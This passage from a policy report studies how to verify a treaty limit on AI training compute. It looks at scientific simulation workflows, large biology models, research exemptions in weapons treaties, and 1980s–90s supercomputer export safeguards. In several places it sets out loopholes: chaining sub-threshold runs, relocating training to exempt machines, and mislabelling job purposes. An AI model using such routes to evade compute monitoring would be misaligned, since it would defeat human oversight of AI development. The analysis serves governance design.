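| All chip-hours, at 40% of 16-bit peak | 1.2 × 10^22 | Yes |
| Chip-hours on training nodes, at the same rate | 3.5 × 10^20 | No |
| Estimated operations, simulation and training | 2 × 10^20 | No |
| Estimated operations, training only | 2 × 10^19 | No |

The highest count is about 600 times the lowest. A verifier with only the scheduler's record would have to use the first row's method, and would class a plasma experiment as AI training that needs approval. Splitting the work into smaller jobs would still leave its classification unclear. The team also ran a chain of five smaller jobs, each continuing from the previous job's saved weights. If each used its full five hours, the first row's method would put the chain at 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP, although no single job would cross the threshold.

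One fix is to count only the network's operations and treat the simulations as a source of data. That works for the Recycler, but the rule would need careful wording. Reinforcement learning of language models also generates training data during the run, and can use a lot of compute to do so. A rule that excluded all data generation would exclude that compute too. A narrower rule could exclude only data generation by programs that contain no trained network, such as the plasma code.

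The team's terminology would not help a verifier either. Rao and colleagues call their network a "frontier model", but its main part, the encoder, has only two layers, while large language models usually have dozens.

### A network that chooses the next simulation

Proteins fold and change shape slowly compared with a simulation's time step, and a long simulation mostly shows the molecule jiggling in a shape it has already taken. DeepDriveMD, a system from 2019, uses a neural network to avoid this waste. *Scalable HPC and AI Infrastructure for COVID-19 Therapeutics* (2020) describes its cycle. First, the system runs many short simulations of the same molecule side by side. The network then trains on the results and learns to summarise each shape in a few numbers, so that similar shapes end up close together. Next, the system uses the network to pick out unusual shapes. It starts new simulations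 from those shapes, stops existing simulations that are stuck, and repeats the cycle.

*Coupling streaming AI and HPC ensembles to achieve 100-1000x faster biomolecular simulations* (2021) reports that, in three tests, simulation coupled to a neural network reached its result between 10 and 1,000 times faster than simulation without one, with the largest gain for protein folding. A centre that had to forbid the training step would therefore lose far more science than the training's share of computing hours suggests.

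A user might not be able to declare that share in advance. The original *DeepDriveMD* (2019) could shift accelerators between simulation and training during a run, depending on how well the network was learning. Newer tools are more flexible. In Colmena, which *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026) lists among the current systems, a steering program reacts to each finished task and can submit, reorder or cancel others. To describe such a job accurately, the user would have to declare a range or a cap on training.

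The scheduler also cannot distinguish the separate tasks in these workflows. Tummalapalli, Morozov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Overcoming Orchestration Bottlenecks at Exascale* that ordinary schedulers cannot start tasks fast enough for these workflows, so users reserve a large block of nodes and run their own task manager inside it. The team's own task manager, EnsembleLauncher, ran eight million small tasks on 8,192 of Aurora's nodes. In one materials-design workflow they describe, inference tasks last under half a second and some simulations last more than 25 minutes, but the centre's scheduler would record the whole workflow as one job. The task manager saves a list of task definitions so that it can recover from a crash, and a verifier could ask for that file. However, users can add tasks while the task manager runs, so the list may not exist when the job starts.

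### How common coupled workflows are

Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov (2025), in *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing*, found about 228,000 scientific papers published since 2000 whose acknowledgements mention supercomputing. Roughly 16% of those from 2024 used AI methods. Most of these applied AI to a problem in another field, and only about 4% of the supercomputing papers were about AI itself.

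The 16% covers more than coupled workflows, since it includes papers that trained a network on its own or used one to analyse results after a simulation had finished. It also counts a paper based on a hundred GPU-hours the same as one based on a million, which may partly explain why it is so far below the French figure of 80% of accelerator-hours. Tummalapalli and colleagues, who build tools for coupled workflows, describe a shift towards them from single large simulations but give no percentage. Coupled workflows are probably a growing minority of projects. On the largest machines, they are common enough that an exemption covering only pure simulation would fail in ordinary use.

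A centre could at least ask users how they plan to couple AI with a simulation. *What Artificial Intelligence can do for High-Performance Computing systems?* (2026) summarises an existing scheme that distinguishes AI that replaces part of a simulation, AI that steers one and AI that runs alongside one. These categories describe only the network's role, so users would also need to declare whether any weights change during the job.

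### Large models trained only on scientific data

Other scientific networks need no simulation once they have their data, and some are as large as language models. The table lists one or two such networks from each of several fields.

| Model | Field | Weights | Training FLOP | Where it was trained | Highest limit passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM | Weather and climate | 31 million | about 5 × 10^22 at 40% of peak | Google's TPUs | Monitored, if that estimate holds |
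| UMA-medium | Materials and molecules | 1.4 billion, 50 million active | roughly 10^21 | Meta | None |
| ESM3, largest version | Proteins | 98 billion | 1.07 × 10^24 | Andromeda, a private H100 cluster | Strict |
| Evo 2, largest version | Genomes | 40 billion | 2.2 × 10^24 | Nvidia's cloud service on Amazon's servers | Strict |

Weather networks can be much larger than NeuralGCM. AERIS, which ran at 10 exaflops on Aurora, has versions with up to 80 billion weights.

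UMA, which Meta released in 2025, predicts the energy of a group of atoms and the forces between them. Its training data covers about half a billion atomic structures, with some 30 billion atoms in total. If each atom counts as a token, the six-FLOP rule gives about 10^19 FLOP for one pass through the data. But the network applies its weights to each pair of neighbouring atoms, and an atom may have dozens of neighbours, so a few passes would take more like 10^21 FLOP. Even if the true figure were several times higher, UMA would still be under the Monitored Threshold.

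Most protein models are small too. *ProtModernBERT* (2026) gives training compute of about 10^21 FLOP for one version of ESM2, a predecessor of ESM3, and 6 × 10^21 for ProtBERT, an older model. It treats estimates from the six-FLOP rule as a lower bound on the compute actually used.

#### Evo 2 and ESM3

Evo 2 learns to predict the next letter of a DNA sequence, much as a language model predicts the next word. The training data held 9 trillion letters, according to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), and each letter is one token. The model has 40 billion weights, so the rule gives 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice the Strict Threshold and about a third of the compute used to train Apertus 70B. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* describes several months of training on more than 2,000 H100s. Three months on that many chips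 at 40% of peak would be about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, so here too an estimate from chip-hours alone would be nearly three times too high.

ESM3, from the startup EvolutionaryScale, works with a protein's sequence, three-dimensional structure and function, and can fill in whichever parts the user leaves out. The developers' paper, *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (2024), reports that the largest version has 98 billion weights and was trained on 771 billion unique tokens using 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP. Multiplying those weights and tokens by six gives only 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is below the ban's threshold. The likely explanation is that training repeated the data, since the stated FLOP would correspond to a little over two passes through the unique tokens. If a declaration listed the size of the dataset instead of the number of tokens processed, ESM3 would wrongly appear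 to fall below the threshold.

Neither ESM3 nor Evo 2 was trained on a public supercomputer. Nvidia's *EvolutionaryScale Debuts With ESM3 Generative AI Model for Protein Design* names Andromeda as the cluster used for ESM3, and Evo 2 was trained on a commercial cloud. An exemption covering only national laboratories and universities would not have helped either model, but it could lead developers to train their successors on public machines. Training another Evo 2 on Jean Zay's H100 partition would take about six weeks if no one else used the partition.

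### Whether narrow models should be exempt

The main argument for an exemption is that these models can do very little outside their fields. Evo 2 writes DNA and ESM3 designs proteins, but neither can write software, plan or persuade, so neither is an obvious step towards the superhuman AI that MIRI fears. The European Commission took a similar view in its guidelines on the EU AI Act. As a rule of thumb, it treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, images or video from text. The Commission reasons that a model with language can communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that "no other modality confers such a wide range of capabilities". It gives models for "weather patterns or physical systems" as examples that fall outside the category.

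Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, think that this leaves out dangerous biological models. They divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They also argue that ESM3 is general within biology because it can do many different protein-design tasks with little retraining.

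One key disagreement is over whether a tool matters only if it makes an attack possible by itself. Qureshi and colleagues attribute this stricter standard to Peppin and colleagues (2025), who think current biological tools are unlikely to add much real-world risk. The opposing argument is that the chance of a successful attack is the product of the chances at each step. If a model made four steps each a fifth more likely to succeed, the overall chance would roughly double, even though no single step had changed much. The arithmetic is sound, but nobody has measured the effect at any step, and Qureshi and colleagues say their own ratings are subjective.

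Tests of the models partly support both sides. In *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model*, researchers used Evo, the predecessor of Evo 2, to design working genes by giving it the DNA that normally surrounds genes of the desired kind. As a precaution, Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from its training data. But *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) found that further training could recover some of the missing ability, such as predicting the effects of mutations. The predictions were only modestly accurate, and the researchers did not yet consider the model a real-world threat.

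A compute limit is a poor tool for this risk in any case. Qureshi and colleagues worry most about the smallest ESM3, which anyone can download, and they give its training compute as 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP. That figure belongs to the largest version, which users can reach only through the company's servers. The smallest has 1.4 billion weights, so even one pass through the full dataset would take about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP, which is under the Monitored Threshold. The draft would ban training the version with controlled access but would not cover the one anyone can download. Some remedies that Qureshi and colleagues suggest would fit the problem better, such as adding biological models to export-control lists or letting regulators designate a model by its abilities.

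The other objection to an exemption is that training a narrow model can teach people how to train a general one. Evo 2's design, StripedHyena 2, handles inputs of a million tokens and, according to Nvidia, trains significantly faster than a transformer. An earlier StripedHyena was a language model, so developers have already used versions of the design for both language and biology. The software also overlaps, since Nvidia's *Evo2 Recipe* builds on Megatron Bridge, a library that developers also use to train large language models.

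This objection is more serious under the MIRI draft, which also restricts research into better training methods. It applies most to groups that invent new methods, such as a faster architecture for modeling DNA, which may also improve language models even if the group's own training run is small. A group that trains a weather network with standard software learns little that language-model developers do not already know. The draft could therefore exempt a narrow model from the FLOP limits and still require separate review of the research on its architecture.

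## Research exemptions in arms control, and safeguards on exported supercomputers

Earlier arms-control agreements also had to leave room for science. Chemists need small amounts of nerve agent to test antidotes, and some scientific instruments contain fissile material. Four agreements from 1972 to 1993 let such work continue, under very different rules. The closest precedent for a shared supercomputer, however, comes from export sales in the 1980s and 1990s, when the United States sold supercomputers abroad on condition that buyers used them only for approved work.

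### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons but leaves most of the chemical industry alone. Under the treaty, a toxic chemical is not a weapon if its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, the official text from the treaty's inspection body, lists four permitted purposes: peaceful uses such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against chemical weapons; military uses that do not depend on toxicity; and law enforcement, including riot control.

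The treaty also limits quantities of the most dangerous chemicals, which are listed in Schedule 1 and include sarin and VX. The limits are in its verification annex (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, *Annex on Implementation and Verification*). A country may hold Schedule 1 chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. It may never have more than one tonne in total or acquire more than one tonne in a year. The yearly limit prevents a country from making a tonne, using it up and making another the next month.

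Within the national ceiling, the rules depend on where the work happens.

| Place | Permitted purposes | Production limit | Declared and inspected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The single small-scale facility (one per country) | All four | The national tonne | Yes |
| One other facility for protective work | Protective | 10 kg a year | Yes |
| Other approved facilities | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | 10 kg a year each | Yes |
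| Laboratories | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | Under 100 g a year each | No |

The single small-scale facility also has equipment limits. No reaction vessel may exceed 100 litres, the combined volume of all vessels larger than 5 litres may not exceed 500 litres, and the production lines may not run continuously. Inspectors can check these limits by looking at the plant, whatever it is making that day.

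A country must declare a new facility's location and technical description at least 180 days before the facility starts work. It must then submit a forecast at least 90 days before each year begins and a report on actual activity within 90 days after the year ends. For the small-scale facility, that report covers the quantity of each chemical made, received, used and stored, the methods and raw materials, and the purpose of the use. Inspectors can therefore check whether the figures are consistent. At the 10 kg facilities, they also check that the quantities make sense for the declared purpose and that nobody is making an undeclared Schedule 1 chemical.

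The notice requirement in these rules proved too strict for ordinary medicine. Countries had to give 30 days' notice before sending any Schedule 1 chemical abroad, even a few milligrams of saxitoxin, a shellfish poison with diagnostic uses. A 1999 amendment let them give notice at the time of transfer for medical or diagnostic shipments of 5 milligrams or less.

The 100 g level leaves a larger gap. A few milligrams of nerve agent can kill a person, so a laboratory could legally make enough to kill many people without declaring any of it, although using it that way would break the treaty. The limits suit the threat the drafters had in mind, military stockpiles of thousands of tonnes. In 2018, someone used a Novichok nerve agent to poison a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. Novichoks were not on Schedule 1 at the time, but member states added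 them with effect from June 2020. OPCW (2020) told governments that the existing declaration rules would apply to the new entries, so updating the list did not require a new exemption.

The best-known dispute over a CWC exemption concerns the one for law enforcement, which has no numerical limit. In 2002, Russian forces ended a hostage siege by pumping an aerosol of fentanyl-like drugs into a Moscow theatre, and more than 120 hostages died. Governments argued for years about whether this counted as law enforcement. In 2021, member states decided, over Russia's objection, that the exemption does not cover using such drugs in aerosol form.

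### Nuclear material

Countries without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA's *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)*, the model for these inspection agreements, sets the goal of detecting the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material in time to act, so inspectors can ignore very small amounts.

Paragraph 36 exempts some uses, such as gram quantities of fissile material in instrument sensors. Paragraph 37 exempts material for any use, up to national limits. The limit is one kilogram for "special fissionable material", meaning plutonium and enriched uranium, and higher for less sensitive material, such as 20 tonnes for thorium.

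The one-kilogram limit weights each material by how useful it would be in a bomb. Plutonium counts at its full weight. Uranium enriched to 20% or more counts at its weight multiplied by its enrichment, so a country could exempt about 1.1 kg of 90% enriched uranium. For uranium enriched to less than 20%, the multiplier is five times the square of the enrichment. At 4%, typical of power-station fuel, the multiplier is 0.008, and the allowance rises to 125 kg. The exemption covers up to 1 kg of plutonium, an eighth of the 8 kg that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for one bomb.

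A laboratory gets the exemption only if its government asks the IAEA for it, and the American version of the rule, NRC's *Exemption from IAEA safeguards*, works the same way. Under paragraph 38, exempt material comes back under inspection if anyone processes or stores it together with inspected material. That condition would be hard to apply to a shared supercomputer, where exempt and non-exempt jobs would run side by side every day.

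The main known breaches did not depend on this exemption. Before 1991, Iraq ran a large secret weapons programme, partly at a site that IAEA inspectors visited regularly, but most of the work was undeclared. The IAEA still tightened its rules with the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. Countries that accept it must report the quantity, use and location of material exempted under paragraph 37, although the material remains exempt from routine inspection.

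INFCIRC/153 also has a much looser exemption, in paragraph 14, which lets a country withdraw nuclear material from inspection for a military use other than explosives, such as a submarine reactor. The country must report the total amount and composition of the material, but the amount is not limited, and the arrangement may not involve "any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity". Arms-control specialists have long worried that a country could use this exemption to move weapons material out of inspectors' reach.

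### Tanks and aircraft

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, signed in 1990, limited NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact to 20,000 tanks each in Europe, with similar limits on artillery, aircraft and other equipment. These limits did not cover equipment "used exclusively for the purposes of research and development". *Article III*, an analysis of the treaty's counting rules on the Federation of American Scientists' website, explains how the exemption worked.

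The research exemption had no numerical ceiling, but a country had to apply it in line with its "normal practices" from before the treaty. In the FAS example, a country that had always kept about 50 tanks for research could not suddenly claim 500. Countries reported their exempt equipment each year. If a country reported an unusually high number in more than two successive years, the others could ask for an explanation in a joint committee. FAS argues that a country claiming an exemption carried the burden of proof.

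This approach works best when research needs change slowly. Scientific use of AI has no stable normal level, so honest growth would look like abuse when compared with a baseline from before the agreement. Waiting for more than two annual reports would also be too slow for machines that can pass the Strict Threshold in days.

The serious dispute under this treaty was about which organisations held the equipment. The Soviet Union had moved three army divisions into its navy's coastal defence forces, and it argued that the limits did not apply to equipment held by naval infantry, coastal defence and some other organisations. The other 21 signatories disagreed, and according to FAS the argument delayed ratification for several months. The Soviet Union then accepted legally binding commitments that kept nearly all of this equipment within the overall limits and put separate limits on the rest.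 An AI agreement that exempted everything at a national laboratory would similarly tempt a government to move a training project there.

Russia suspended the treaty in December 2007 and stopped supplying data (UK Ministry of Defence, 2014). Without annual reports, other countries could no longer check Russia's exemptions or its total forces.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 separates banned from permitted work by purpose alone. It bans biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The treaty set no numerical limits, created no inspectorate and required no routine declarations. Such limits would have been less useful than they are for chemicals, because a laboratory can grow a large amount of bacteria from a tiny sample.

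The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three depositary governments, secretly expanded its weapons programme soon after signing. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation set up in the early 1970s as a civilian biotechnology enterprise. It did make vaccines and medicines, which gave it a plausible reason to own fermenters and dangerous microbes. By most accounts, the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people.

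In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth but could not demand an inspection, and the Biological Weapons Convention's only formal remedy was a complaint to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The first detailed inside account came in 1989, when a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain. When American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites in 1991, their hosts still said the work was defensive. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted in 1992 that the offensive programme had existed.

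The Soviet case is the strongest evidence against an exemption based only on purpose. The programme ran for about two decades under a treaty that banned it, and outsiders learned the details mainly from people who had worked in it. A quantity limit alone would probably not have stopped it, since the Soviet government would have lied about quantities too. But a duty to declare sites and admit inspectors would have given other countries specific claims to check.

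The purpose of research can be unclear even when nobody is hiding a weapons programme. In 2001, *The New York Times* revealed that the United States had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet to study the threat. American officials considered this protective research, but some arms-control specialists thought the work violated the Biological Weapons Convention.

### Supercomputers sold abroad

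In the early 1980s, American and Japanese companies dominated the market for the fastest computers, which could forecast the weather but also help design nuclear weapons. The United States and Japan have coordinated their export controls since 1984 under the "Supercomputer Regime", according to *Export Controls* (1998), a report by GAO, the auditors of the US Congress. Without it, a buyer who disliked one country's conditions could have gone to the other. The US Department of State's *Domestic Safeguards for Supercomputers* (1985) records a meeting where US officials debated safeguards for supercomputers at home, and mentions an existing international rule that denied access to nationals of Soviet-bloc and other proscribed countries.

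#### The Indian weather computer

India wanted a supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. After a year of deadlock over safeguards, negotiators reached a tentative agreement in December 1986 on a $15 million machine, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* reported. India and the United States signed the agreement in October 1987 and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*, also signed guidelines for future computer sales.

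The machine, a Cray X-MP, went to a weather forecasting centre in New Delhi. Martin and Raghuram (1996) write in *Fray over Cray* that it stayed under direct US security until 1994, and that the United States did not allow its use for space or nuclear research. The restrictions had some effect. Auerbach (1993), reprinted in *Delayed delivery obsoleted a Cray XMP-EA SN1205 before delivery* (2021), reports that the Indian press complained in 1992 that Indian engineers had been unable to use the Cray for "urgent calculations" on a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles. Cray officials, who were defending another sale at the time, cited the story as proof that safeguards worked. It shows that the centre refused an open request, which is easier than noticing a weapons calculation that a user has labelled as weather research.

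The other sale, of a $10 million machine Cray had built for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, fell through. US agencies argued for two years about how to prevent the machine's use for nuclear weapons and missiles, and India withdrew in December 1992. By then the country had spent a similar sum developing its own supercomputer, the Param, which linked up to 256 small, widely available computers.

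Auerbach reports that the latest Param was 28 times as powerful as the Cray that India had tried to buy, and that 14 buyers had ordered one, including two research institutes in Russia. The United States had no control over how anyone used these machines. Gary Milhollin, an arms-control campaigner, still considered the policy a success because it had forced India to do the work itself. The Param may have been less powerful than its makers said. In 1998, according to GAO, US Department of Energy officials estimated its performance at about 2,000 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), the measure then used for export controls. That was far below the leading American machines, but India had not let the officials test it.

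#### The conditions

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) lists 36 conditions that the US government could attach to an export licence. The government chose which ones to apply, so few buyers would have faced all 36. The buyer had to sign a safeguard plan, and the buyer's own government had to certify it.

Some conditions governed access. Security staff would approve users, issue passwords and keep the machine in one secure building. Nobody could connect it to computers outside the centre without US permission. The exporter would do all maintenance, and only its representatives could see or change the operating system's source code. The operating system produced the usage logs, so a buyer who could alter it could also alter the logs.

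Other conditions governed programs. A user could write and test a program in "development mode", where security staff could inspect it at any time. To use the machine's full power, the user had to move the program into "production mode". Security staff and the exporter's representatives first had to certify that the program matched an approved use, and the user could not change it after the move. The operating system also recorded how each production job behaved so that staff could build a statistical profile of the program, an early form of fingerprinting.

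Universities and other buyers with many kinds of users had to set up a peer review group with an expert from each department. The group reviewed every request for computer time, set an expected level of use for each project and reported monthly on any run that exceeded it. A licence could also cap the processor time available each month.

Finally, security staff would inspect the logs daily and keep them for at least a year. An independent consultant, approved by both governments and paid by the buyer, would audit the machine every quarter. US officials or the exporter could inspect it at short notice at least once a year, examine stored programs and data, and monitor jobs remotely.

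These safeguards include most of the measures since proposed for checking AI jobs. The bureau estimated that each usage or access log would take five minutes and each monthly report half an hour, but those figures leave out the larger burden of inspecting programs and keeping staff on site. The rule on fixed programs would also help less with AI training, since the same training program can produce a weather model or a language model depending on the user's data and settings.

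US agencies disagreed about whether safeguards could work on a machine with many users. The Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers* describes an argument over the sale of a Cray supercomputer that Israeli university scientists would share. The manufacturer thought weapons designers would avoid an open network because they would not want to expose their data and programs. The Department of Energy came to support the sale because it thought scientists who wanted to work on a bomb would be less likely to get caught on smaller computers of their own. An official who opposed the sale replied that "safeguards are impossible with such wide access".

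Both arguments apply to today's shared machines, where staff would notice a large secret project but could miss a small one.

#### What officials checked

By 1998, the US government was not using its strongest powers. The table compares the licence conditions with what Commerce Department officials told GAO.

| Condition available | Practice in 1998 |
|---|---|
| Review of usage logs | Officials may have done this in the past but no longer did |
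| Inspection at short notice | None carried out |
| Remote monitoring of jobs | None carried out |
| Checks that the buyer followed the safeguard plan | Left to the exporter |

Leaving the checks to exporters created a conflict of interest, because a company that reported its customer would probably lose that customer. The government visited some machines, but GAO found that these visits confirmed only where a computer was. Experts from the US nuclear weapons laboratories told GAO that it is easy to conceal what a computer is doing, and that the visiting officials had no computer training. Finding out what a machine was doing would have meant examining its internal data, which GAO called "costly and intrusive". Britain, France and Germany carried out the checks themselves and sent the United States the results, but did not admit US inspectors.

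After some embarrassing sales, Congress ordered the Commerce Department to visit every computer above 2,000 MTOPS exported to a country of concern. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) reports that companies exported 390 such computers in the first year, and that officials had completed checks on 104 of them, or 27%. China had 187 of the other 286, and it had allowed no visits before June 1998. The department described all 104 checks as favourable, meaning that an official had seen the computer and noticed nothing inconsistent with the licence or exemption. One unfinished check found that a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military user. Visits could therefore reveal that a computer had gone to the wrong user, but they were poor at detecting misuse by the approved one.

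#### The Russian weapons laboratories

In autumn 1995, two American companies applied for licences to sell computers to Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70, Russia's main nuclear weapons laboratories. The stated purpose was to monitor pollution in groundwater and the atmosphere, according to press reports cited in *Export Controls*, a GAO official's testimony to Congress (Johnson, 1997). The US government asked for more information. Russia's atomic energy minister replied that these computers were for civilian work, but that he also wanted a more powerful one to help maintain the nuclear stockpile. The United States turned the laboratories down in October 1996, according to the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Says “No” to Supercomputers for Russia’s Nuclear Weapon Labs*.

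By then, Chelyabinsk-70 already had American machines. Silicon Graphics had sent it four computers worth $650,000 that September without a licence, according to the Arms Control Association. Johnson cites press reports that a European distributor had also sold the ministry an IBM computer for $7 million. The ministry had told one seller that it would use the computer to model water pollution from radioactive substances. The minister announced the purchases in January 1997, and ministry officials said the computers would help maintain the nuclear arsenal.

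Before these sales, the laboratories probably had no computer faster than about 3,500 MTOPS. Johnson estimates that Chelyabinsk-70 could link its new machines into a cluster of about 9,000 MTOPS, and that the ministry's other purchases could raise this to 14,000. GAO later counted 17 computers sent illegally to a Russian weapons laboratory. In July 1998, an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 export violations and paid the maximum fine of $8.5 million.

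The licensing system had worked when companies applied for a licence, because officials refused to accept a vague statement about pollution. It failed when a seller skipped the application, since a machine sold without a licence had no safeguard plan, logs or inspections. Since 1996, exporters had also been responsible for judging whether a customer was civilian, which should not have been difficult in this case. The Wisconsin Project's *Russia’s Nuclear Labs Get U.S. Supercomputers* points out that a 1995 Commerce Department guide for exporters listed Chelyabinsk's product as "development of nuclear weapons".

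#### Why the controls faded

The main reason was that ordinary computers caught up. The 1996 rule raised the licensing threshold for civilian buyers in countries such as India, China and Russia to 7,000 MTOPS, because officials expected such computers to be widely available within two years. According to GAO, approved licences fell from 395 in the 1995 fiscal year to 42 in 1997. As a result, far fewer machines came with safeguards. In about 1999, officials expected single chips to pass 2,000 MTOPS within months, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security website. They had also concluded that no clear line separated military from civilian levels of computing power. One H100 is thousands of times faster than the 1996 threshold.

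Buyers could also link small computers into a large one, as India had done. IT World Canada reported that the Bush administration used this argument when it raised the limits again in 2002. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) removed the section of the regulations on high-performance computers, but US regulations reproduced by CustomsMobile in August 2026 still require security safeguards for exports of such machines.

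GAO found that the study behind the 1996 decision offered no data showing that these computers were uncontrollable. It also found that countries of concern could not easily buy equivalents elsewhere without restrictions, and that the later increases were inadequately justified. The government may therefore have given up some controls too early, partly to help an industry that wanted to sell more computers.

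According to the study, computers are hard to control when they are small, cheap, easy to upgrade and sold in large numbers through resellers. The owner of a large shared supercomputer today can upgrade it by adding nodes, but it has none of the other features. It is closer to the Indian Cray than to the workstations that the export rules failed to control. Individual accelerators are much more like the workstations.

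### What made exemptions hold

The exemptions with the best record limit both the purpose of the work and a quantity that inspectors can measure. The one-tonne limit for chemicals and the one-kilogram limit for nuclear material are national totals, so a government cannot get a larger allowance by spreading the work across more laboratories. The chemical rules require countries to declare exempt work above a low level, and nuclear inspectors came to want the same. In both cases the government has to approve the facility or request the exemption, so other countries can hold it responsible. This record is only modest evidence, since undetected violations would not appear in it. Such rules also achieve little if officials stop using their powers to inspect, as happened with the supercomputer safeguards.

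Quantity limits work well for nerve agents because researchers need far less than an army does. The United States and Russia each declared stockpiles of tens of thousands of tonnes, while the research ceiling is one tonne. AI has no such gap at the Strict Threshold, the amount of training compute above which the MIRI draft bans training. Evo 2, which models DNA, took more than twice that amount to train, so a limit low enough to stop a general-purpose model trained with as much compute would also stop some scientific work.

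The other difference is that chemicals are used up, while computing capacity is not. Inspectors can compare the sarin a laboratory has left with the amount it made and the amount it says it used. An accelerator has the same capacity after a job as before it, so a verifier has to rely on records made while the job was running. However, unused computing time cannot be stockpiled, so a government that wanted to train a secret model would have to take time from declared machines or hide some machines altogether.

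Users can keep what they make with those hours. Sixteen H100s can reach the Monitored Threshold about 20 times a year. If each run stayed just under the threshold and continued from the weights saved by the last, the model would receive about 2 × 10^23 FLOP of training in a year. The CWC deals with the equivalent problem by limiting what a country acquires in a year as well as what it holds. An annual cap on a supercomputer's total hours would not work the same way, because it would also count hours spent on simulations. The cap would have to apply to training alone, so the verifier would first have to know which jobs were training.

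## Writing the exemption

A drafter can exempt scientific work based on the size of the training run, its stated purpose, the facility that hosts it, or the type of model or data, or through case-by-case approval. Existing laws usually combine two or more of these methods. The table gives example wording for each, assuming an agreement that uses the MIRI draft's limits.

| Exempt by | Example wording | Advantage | Loophole |
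|---|---|---|---|
| Size of run | Training below 10^22 FLOP needs no approval. | A verifier can check a number without judging the science. | Users can split a run, or start from a model that someone else has trained. |
| Stated purpose | The limits do not apply to training solely for scientific research. | Scientists can carry on as before. | AI research is also scientific research. |
| Facility | The limits do not apply to the machines listed in Annex A. | The list is short and the sites are known. | A government can move a forbidden project onto a listed machine. |
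| Type of model or data | The limits do not apply to models that learn only from measurements or simulations of nature. | The rule addresses generality, which is what makes a model worrying. | Someone has to inspect the data, and users can mix in text. |
| Case-by-case approval | The technical body may authorise any run it judges safe. | Reviewers can handle cases that nobody foresaw. | Decisions can be slow or political. |

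### What existing texts do

#### Size

The MIRI draft's only automatic exemption is for small training runs. Under Article IV, anyone may train a model below the Monitored Threshold of 10^22 FLOP without oversight or approval. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models by their abilities, but nobody can confidently predict those before training, so they use compute as a substitute. They chose 10^22 because models trained with that much compute had so far appeared harmless and hobbyists would not exceed it by accident.

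Two other laws set much higher thresholds with milder consequences. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission and manage the model's risks, but may contest the presumption. The Commission can also impose these duties on a model below the threshold. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report training above 10^26 operations. Neither threshold was meant as the limit for a ban. If a drafter used the European one that way, the ban would probably not cover any language model known to have been trained on a public supercomputer by 2026.

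#### Purpose

The EU AI Act does not apply to models developed and used "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", or to most research and testing before a model goes on the market. This is workable because the Act mainly regulates products. A developer who trains a model as research loses the exclusion when they sell it. A limit on training can't rely on a later check like this, because the weights exist as soon as the run ends. An AI company could also truthfully call its largest training run research.

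The MIRI draft encourages some scientific AI research but does not exempt it from the limits on training runs. Article VIII, which restricts research, describes "application-specific" AI research as "permitted and encouraged", and gives climate modelling, drug discovery and materials science as examples. Training runs are restricted by Article IV, which contains no exception for research that Article VIII allows. The draft could therefore ban the training of a climate network that took 2 × 10^24 FLOP, even though it encourages that kind of research. To protect such work, a drafter has to put the exemption in Article IV.

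Some rules require a signed promise about how chips will be used. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an export rule no longer in force, let buyers in close US allies receive AI chips after signing a one-time certificate. Among other things, they promised not to rent out the chips to train controlled AI models for customers from other countries without permission. Only buyers receiving the equivalent of about 16,000 H100s, enough to pass the Strict Threshold in two days, had to send the certificate to the government. Such a promise makes a violation easier to punish but does not help detect one.

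#### Facility

The same export rule had an exception that let each small buyer receive chips equivalent to about 1,700 H100s per calendar year. That is roughly a hundred times the largest cluster the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored, and enough to perform 10^24 FLOP in 17 days. The allowance renewed every January, so a buyer could build a large machine over several years without exceeding it.

The 2023 executive order also used machine size, but only to decide which owners had to report. The threshold was 10^20 operations per second in one data centre, or about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. El Capitan, JUPITER and Alps all fall below this at 16 bits, but Argonne's planned Solstice would exceed it.

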